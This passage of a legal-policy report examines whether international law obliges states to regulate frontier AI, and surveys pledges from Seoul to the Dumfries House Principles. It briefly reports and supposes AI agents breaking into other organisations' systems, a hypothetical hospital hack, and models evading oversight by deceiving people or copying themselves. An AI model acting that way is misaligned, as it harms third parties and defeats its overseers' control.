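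Two other cases offer limited support for a duty to act. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to low-lying islands 10 to 15 years in the future. It found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to family life and to their culture. It found no violation of their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court relied on the precautionary principle after a cyanide spill at a gold mine. Romania had failed to assess the risks properly and inform the public, but the court based its judgment on the right to private and family life, not the right to life. General Comment 36 expressly endorses precaution, but only in its discussion of the environment.

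### Extinction risk and the cost of caution

Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept but cannot quantify, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. Druzin and colleagues put extinction by AI in the last group. In a 2022 survey they cite, more than a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They argue that this much alarm among experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and that waiting for proof could be fatal because humanity may have only one chance to keep control.

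The ICJ's opinion on climate change partly supports the view that states are already obliged to act on AI. The court considers both the probability and the severity of harm, so an extremely severe harm can matter even if it is unlikely. A more probable or more serious harm demands a higher standard of conduct, as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog emphasises in its analysis. But the court called the standard for climate change "stringent" after finding the risk "indisputably established", based on reports by the UN's climate panel, and the risk of extinction by AI is still disputed.

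The break-ins of summer 2026 make it easier to show plausible indications of risk because they are evidence that developers can lose control of models. They don't show that such a loss could be permanent or kill everyone.

The legal argument would be stronger if it relied on smaller disasters. Several developers have said that they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. A government can hardly call these dangers unforeseeable when companies name them in their own safety frameworks. Such a disaster could kill many people, which is enough to engage the right to life.

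Critics of precaution argue that it could deprive people of AI's benefits. The law professor John McGinnis argues that these benefits are certain while experts disagree about existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. Castro and McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warn that precautionary rules would hold back innovation, economic growth and social progress. Many critics draw on *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. The right to life raises the same problem. UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect life, and a rule that delayed a useful medical system could lead to deaths.

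Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein made an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. For these he proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators keep a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest effective measures. This answers the critics who cite him against all precaution, but it doesn't establish a legal duty, since Sunstein was writing about wise policy. Any duty based on his principle would also be limited to cost-effective measures. Secure storage of model weights and tests before release would probably qualify, while a long worldwide halt would be much harder to justify.

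### The no-harm rule as another route

Under the no-harm rule, a state might also have a duty to act because AI developed on its territory could harm other states. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the ICJ held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The case did not concern the environment, which makes it a useful precedent for AI, although a government could argue that it had not "knowingly" allowed such acts.

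Most of the later development has been in environmental law. In its climate opinion, the ICJ confirmed that states have a customary duty to exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) points out that this duty and the duty to cooperate bind all states, whichever climate treaties they have joined. IGSD's *Three Highest Courts, One Message* (2026) finds that ITLOS and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights agree with the ICJ that deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions are necessary.

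A state has to use the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed. If it doesn't use those means, it commits a wrongful act. The ICJ listed what this duty involves, and the right-hand column below applies that list to AI by analogy, since the court did not discuss AI.

| Element of due diligence | What the ICJ expects on climate change | Possible equivalent for AI |
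|---|---|---|
| Law and enforcement | Rules for public and private operators, with monitoring | Rules for developers that an agency can enforce |
| Scientific information | States actively seek what they need to assess the risk | Government tests, or a duty on developers to share results |
| Standards | States consider binding and non-binding standards | Codes of practice and technical standards |
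| Capabilities | States with more resources do more | The heaviest duties fall on the United States and China |
| Risk assessment | Assessment of particularly significant projects | Assessment before large training runs or releases |
| Notification | States warn and consult others where necessary | A warning to countries whose systems an escaped agent has entered |

The standards the ICJ had in mind were decisions by treaty conferences and recommended technical practices, but a court might add safety standards that governments have endorsed at AI summits. Those voluntary standards would then help define what the law requires of states, even though no company had a legal duty to follow them.

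Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which sets out work by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, concludes that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow AI agents (systems that act on their own) to be developed on their territory. This includes taking care to prevent harm to companies and individuals abroad. The paper also identifies three difficulties: states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and no central authority enforces the rules. Attribution is probably the least serious, because under a due diligence duty the state is responsible for its own failure to supervise the developer.

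In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover harm to people, property and the environment, and would require such activities to have the state's prior authorisation, which comes close to a licensing duty for AI. However, they apply only to harm through physical consequences, which might exclude many cyberattacks, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them.

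Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that the law on compensation for cross-border AI damage is underdeveloped. Better liability rules could give developers a reason to be careful about harms they could afford to pay for. They would be no use after human extinction, and of limited use after any disaster that bankrupted the developer.

For a claim about an AI agent that hacks into a foreign hospital, the no-harm rule seems a better basis than extinction risk and the right to life. The rule would bind China, which has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But it protects other states, so it would do little for people whose own government had failed to protect them.

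### Whether company frameworks would satisfy the duty

Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form regulation should take. If they are right that a duty exists, a government might reply that it has chosen a reasonable way to protect people, because its leading developers have published safety frameworks and outside experts read them.

States have some freedom to choose how they act. The European Court of Human Rights allows them a "margin of appreciation", or room for judgement, and the ICJ judges due diligence according to each state's circumstances. A court would therefore be unlikely to order a state to copy the EU's AI Act or to set a particular limit on training computation.

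States don't seem free to have no law at all. The European Court of Human Rights expects a legislative and administrative framework that effectively deters threats to life. The ICJ expects legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, with enough vigilance to make them work. A voluntary framework provides none of these, because the company can rewrite it and nobody can punish a breach.

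The closest precedent concerns seabed mining. Nauru, a small Pacific state, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared that it could not afford the potential liability. According to a 2010 paper in the records of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, Nauru had discussed whether a state might meet its obligations through a contract with the company. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that a contract alone was not enough and that the state had to take measures within its own legal system. It cited treaty wording that requires laws, regulations and administrative measures.

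A company framework is weaker than that contract would have been, since a contract gives the state something to enforce and one party normally can't change it alone. The comparison has limits, because the chamber was interpreting a treaty that expressly mentions laws and regulations, and AI has no such treaty. But the ICJ has since used similar language about a duty that binds every state.

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, is based in a country with no AI safety law. Its government knows that Tarn's new model could help novices make a biological weapon, and relies on Tarn's promise to install a filter. Tarn releases the model without the filter. Under General Comment 36, the government could have violated the right to life even before anyone used the model for an attack, because it had no way to make Tarn keep its promise.

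Existing laws would give governments better defences, though of varying strength. The EU could point to compulsory risk assessment, incident reports and the power to recall a model. It doesn't license models before release, but given the margin of appreciation, a court might accept those powers as an adequate substitute. South Korea requires risk management, but its fines seem too small to be an effective deterrent. China requires official approval for public AI services, but its assessment focuses on content. The European Court has held that rules must fit the special features of the dangerous activity, and a content assessment does little to address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

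The United States is the hardest case. International law treats the acts of California, New York and Illinois as acts of the United States, so the federal government could rely on their statutes abroad while opposing them at home. But those statutes require companies to follow their own frameworks and mostly let them choose the safeguards, which a court that wanted compulsory practical measures might find inadequate. The government could also cite general laws on negligence and nuisance, but these contain no rules designed for frontier AI and often take effect only after harm. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing duties of its own, the American position would be much weaker.

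### Who could hear a claim

A duty that no court can apply may still influence governments, but it is unlikely to stop the release of an AI model. Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it already has tribunals and monitoring bodies, which climate campaigners have used. The legal options differ sharply between countries.

| State | Complaint by individuals to the Human Rights Committee | Regional human rights body | Case by another state at the ICJ |
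|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Inter-American Commission, which can only recommend | Only with consent or under a suitable treaty |
| China | No | None | Only with consent or under a suitable treaty |
| South Korea | Yes | None | Only with consent or under a suitable treaty |
| United Kingdom | No | European Court of Human Rights | Yes, with exceptions |
| France | Yes | European Court of Human Rights | Only with consent or under a suitable treaty |

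The covenant is thus hardest to use against the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. The United States ratified it in 1992 but has not accepted complaints from individuals. It has accepted complaints from other states that accept the same procedure, but governments have been very reluctant to bring them, and the Human Rights Committee could only make findings and recommendations. The United States also declared when it ratified that the covenant's main provisions would not apply directly in its courts, so Americans would have difficulty relying on them there.

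People outside the developer's country face another obstacle. The covenant protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The ICJ has held that the covenant can apply when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, but in its climate opinion the court declined to define when that happens. The Human Rights Committee goes further and includes people abroad whose lives a company's activities affect directly and foreseeably. The United States rejects that interpretation. This disagreement matters less for a threat to everyone on Earth, since Americans would be among the victims. However, Americans cannot bring an individual complaint against their government to the committee.

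The European Court of Human Rights can give binding judgments against European states, including Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. In 2024 it ruled for an association of older Swiss women, holding that Switzerland's inadequate climate policy violated the right to private and family life. It did not decide whether the policy also violated the right to life. The court set strict conditions for individual claimants but let the association sue. On the same day it rejected a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because the claimants were not under those countries' jurisdiction. A European who fears American AI would therefore have to sue their own government over what it could have done to protect them.

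National courts may be more promising in some countries. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights when it ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. A court could use the same reasoning to require an AI safety law, but it would need much better evidence of the risk than is available for human extinction caused by AI.

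The most realistic route at the ICJ is another advisory opinion. The UN General Assembly can request one by a vote that no country can veto, as it did on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges could say whether precaution applies to AI and whether voluntary frameworks are enough. Their answer would not bind the United States or China, though national courts and other governments could use it. Supporters of a duty would also risk the judges finding that precaution, as part of general international law, applies only to the environment.

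## International pledges and institutions since Seoul

Courts have not yet ruled on what international law requires of states on AI, but governments have kept signing declarations about the technology. Few of these are meant to be legally binding, but a non-binding text can still define a danger more precisely or set up a body that might later judge whether companies are careful enough.

### What governments agreed in Seoul

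Governments adopted three texts at the summit where companies made the Seoul commitments. Ten countries and the EU agreed on the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement on safety science on 21 May 2024. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer ministerial statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces all three texts. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the ministerial statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

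The declaration is mostly general. Its signatories support cooperation and merely "note" the companies' commitments.

The ministerial statement is more specific and describes two capabilities that could pose severe risks. The first is meaningfully helping non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

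The largest gap in the companies' commitments was that each company could choose its own thresholds. Shared thresholds would have filled that gap, but the ministers promised only to work on proposals, which nobody would have had to adopt.

The statement also refers to Security Council Resolution 1540, which is binding. Since 2004, the resolution has required every state to adopt and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from making or acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A lawyer could argue that a state fails in this duty if it lets a company sell a model that helps terrorists make such weapons. The ministers did not make this argument, and the resolution predates such models by almost two decades.

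### The network of safety institutes

The annex to the declaration led to a lasting institution, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In the network's mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024), the members, including the American and British institutes, planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The network can't require a company to hand over a model, and its members don't have to act on each other's results.

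In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one had also dropped "safety". In 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium and widened the consortium's focus to adoption and innovation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

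Less has changed than the new names imply, since NIST's consortium still has a group on chemical and biological security. But the network's mandate has narrowed. In 2024 its members wanted to suggest ways to reduce risks, while the new name and focus are about measurement. A government can learn from better measurement what a model can do, but it still has to decide how much risk to accept.

The network has produced useful work on measurement. It met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first best-practice guidance, written for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, describes the guidance, which covers how to choose tests that fit the question, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and keep adequate records. In a separate paper, the French institute advised evaluators with limited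 resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Anthropic had run into difficulty with these questions when its biology tests were ambiguous.

This guidance adds precision, and existing laws could give it legal weight. American business groups opposed compulsory audits partly because auditors lacked common standards, and an auditor in Illinois could now use the network's methods. The European Commission is a member of the network and has been able to demand access to models since August 2026. If its AI Office tests a model using the network's methods, a company could face a fine or a recall partly because of results from a voluntary guide. The guide covers how to test a model, but it does not replace the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul.

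### Five pledges compared

The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce those thresholds either. Its main statement, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025), gives priority to wider access, open markets, jobs, sustainability, and safe and trustworthy AI. Officials discussed the network and the company commitments in one track of the summit, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources). China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

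The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, attracted more signatories and had a similarly broad agenda. At a session on science, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that human control should become "a technical reality, not a slogan", as Voice&Data reported in *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance* (2026).

After the break-ins of summer 2026, governments and companies turned their attention back to severe risks. French President Emmanuel Macron convened the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. In December, King Charles III presented the ten voluntary Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where he had brought AI leaders together in September.

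| | Who signed or took part | Deadline | Risk thresholds | Outside testing | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Framework due by February 2025 | Each company sets its own | Optional | None |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | None | None | No commitment | None |
| India summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | None | None | No commitment | None |
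| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | None | None | Yes, "where appropriate" | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | People from at least six AI companies helped to write them | None | Left to a future international agreement | No commitment | None, though reckless developers should answer for their actions |

The first of these pledges was the only one with a deadline, and several companies missed it.

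The Paris Call is the most substantial of the later texts. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments, developers and researchers are to build a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the renamed network. The evaluations should pay particular attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, and to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents.

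Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and set up ways to shut them down. The last promise is a voluntary version of the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

The list of signatories to the international declaration on AI safety and security has notable gaps. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, only five signed the declaration: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The American Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the United States did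 not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considered the Paris Call too weak. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its content, but he told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that voluntary standards had already failed and that the Call would not work unless regulators followed it up.

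The hypothetical case of Tarn, the developer that releases a model without its promised biological filter, supports this criticism. If Tarn had signed the Call, independent experts might have tested the model and found the danger. Their findings on biological weapons would probably be too sensitive for the public repository. Tarn would have a mechanism for shutting the model down, but nobody outside the company could force Tarn to use it.

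The Dumfries House Principles are less demanding than the Paris Call and involve more of the largest companies. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped draft them, as did people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon, which did not sign the Paris Call. According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), the principles describe prudence at the frontier as common sense and state that people must remain responsible when the stakes are highest. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

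One passage that could still matter to lawmakers states that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement. Companies that helped write it would find it awkward to argue later that such limits should remain voluntary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on deciding alone what happens, and that governments should listen to what developers themselves say about the danger.

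### A treaty with limited reach

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI on 17 May 2024. It is the first international treaty to set legally binding rules for AI. States that join must take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and these measures should reflect how severe and likely the harm is. The signatories include the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and the EU, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*.

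A signature alone doesn't oblige a state to carry out the convention. The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but that the EU's governments still had to give final approval at the time. Neither report of the vote names a state that had ratified. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* explains that North Macedonia had also signed without ratifying and planned to study its national law first. American ratification would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

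Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier models. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". A state could try to argue that voluntary frameworks count as such measures, but it must still address the risks in line with the convention's purpose. The convention also lets states exempt national security activities, and it mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use. The research exemption does not apply to testing that could interfere with human rights, which might include a test in which an agent breaks into a hospital's records.

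The convention therefore scores high on obligation and low on precision. It also delegates little authority. A conference of the member states reviews how they apply it, but no court can order a state to regulate a developer.

China has taken a different route. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, according to the Indian newspaper Dinamalar (2026). India did not join. The organisation gives its members a place to negotiate rules. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) describes its purpose as dialogue and cooperation, which falls well short of supervising developers.

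### The G7, the UN and the G20

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has the oldest of the current reporting schemes. Its Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since 2025 companies have been able to answer standard questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes their answers. The published answers make companies easier to compare, but companies describe their own conduct and the OECD doesn't audit them, a weakness much like that of the evidence on the White House pledges.

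When G7 leaders met in Évian in June 2026, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability and labour markets, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Altman told the meeting AI safety should not be left to technology companies. The firmest measure under discussion was a US directive from a week earlier, in which the Trump administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. The other leaders sought to regain access through a "trusted partners" scheme. The administration was willing to restrict frontier models when it saw a threat to national security, but its directive only limited who could use them and set no safety requirements.

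The UN now has two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules for developers. A scientific panel of 40 researchers published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva that month. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the panel with the network of institutes so that more countries help decide what to measure.

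Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, went further in September. In a joint statement, they asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). This is the clearest proposal in the government texts since Seoul for delegating authority to an international body, though the countries asked members only to explore it. The same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

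On 23 November, Guterres added a deadline, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The secretary-general can't impose this deadline, so it depends on governments taking up the request.

Britain hopes to make progress through the G20, which includes the United States, China and most other large economies. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). G20 agreements usually need consensus and have no legal force. A compact that both the United States and China accepted would probably be vague, but unlike the Paris Call, it would cover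 the countries that matter most.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also negotiated directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control.

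US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. An unwritten understanding is hard to enforce, or even to interpret, because each side can later describe it differently.

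The incident channel may prove more useful than the guardrails. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would not require developers to prevent such break-ins. But the American government would have to learn of an incident quickly to warn China in time, which gives it a reason to require fast reports from companies.

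### How a voluntary text can become law

A voluntary text can influence law by serving as a technical standard. Britain and Canada have agreed to develop compatible AI security standards, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). A legislature could refer to such a standard in a statute, a regulator could use it to decide what counts as adequate protection, and a court could consult it in a negligence case. Companies would then have to follow the standard or show they had done something as good, even though no state had signed it as a treaty.

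Declarations are also evidence of what governments knew and accepted. The 28 signatories of the ministerial statement named biological weapons and loss of control as severe risks in 2024, so they can't easily call either danger unforeseeable now. This would help anyone arguing that a state had neglected its duty of precaution. But the same texts can weaken a claim that customary law already requires regulation, because a government that calls its pledge voluntary suggests that it doesn't consider itself legally bound.

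Finally, negotiators can use a voluntary text as the first draft of a treaty. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on when states should tell each other about a release of radioactive material. In April 1986, the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and the Soviet Union admitted it only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, states adopted a convention based on the guidelines, and it took effect in October. Negotiators could use the Paris Call's promises of early warning in the same way after a serious AI accident. Chernobyl is a more encouraging precedent for reporting accidents than for preventing them, since states did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

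Turning a pledge into a treaty can also reduce support for it. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) warns that the Council of Europe's convention may produce more binding commitments but could repel countries that had no say in it. China and most developing countries had no part in drafting the Seoul ministerial statement either.

### One design for a treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². To make large runs detectable, owners of more than about 16 advanced chips would have to keep them in registered facilities, where inspectors would track the chips and check how they were used. The treaty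 would also ban some research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model with less computation.

This design would score high on obligation, precision and delegation. Every developer in the member states would have a risk-limit duty that it could not escape by rewriting its framework. The design would also avoid part of the problem with capability tests, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

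The treaty would limit training to a tenth of the computation at which the EU's strictest duties begin, so companies could not train new models on the scale of those they already sell. Counting chips is also a poor way to judge what a small, efficient model can do. The ban on research is meant to solve that problem, but it would be the hardest part to verify. A government that doubted the risk of extinction would have little reason to accept such severe restrictions. The September proposal, for an institution that convenes states when a threshold is crossed, is much weaker, but governments could start with it and decide on limits later.

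### Groundwork or substitute

The argument that these pledges prepare the way for binding rules rests on how much they have in common. The 2024 ministerial statement, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles all mention weapons and loss of control. The network of institutes has survived two years and a change of American president, and has begun to write the testing methods a treaty would need. Twenty governments have asked for an institution that could verify compliance. If an accident made a treaty politically possible, negotiators would not have to begin by arguing over which dangers it should cover.

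The case that the pledges replace binding rules begins with thresholds. Ministers wanted proposals for them before February 2025, but the later summits adopted none, and almost two years after that date the Paris Call has no common risk limits. Governments could announce progress at each summit without requiring companies to do anything. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, as Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026). That position is reasonable for a government with its own legal system, but it could also excuse having no binding rules.

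Britain offers the most direct evidence of international pledges replacing national law. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. Burnham may believe that a British law would achieve little unless other countries acted too, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. But Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain could require it to report incidents without waiting for the G20.

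The EU passed the AI Act while signing declarations and helping to set up the network of institutes, so international pledges need not delay domestic law. The pledges have been most useful where a regulator already has the power to act on them. In countries without such a regulator, the Manchester Compact would leave a developer as free to release a model as the Seoul commitments did.
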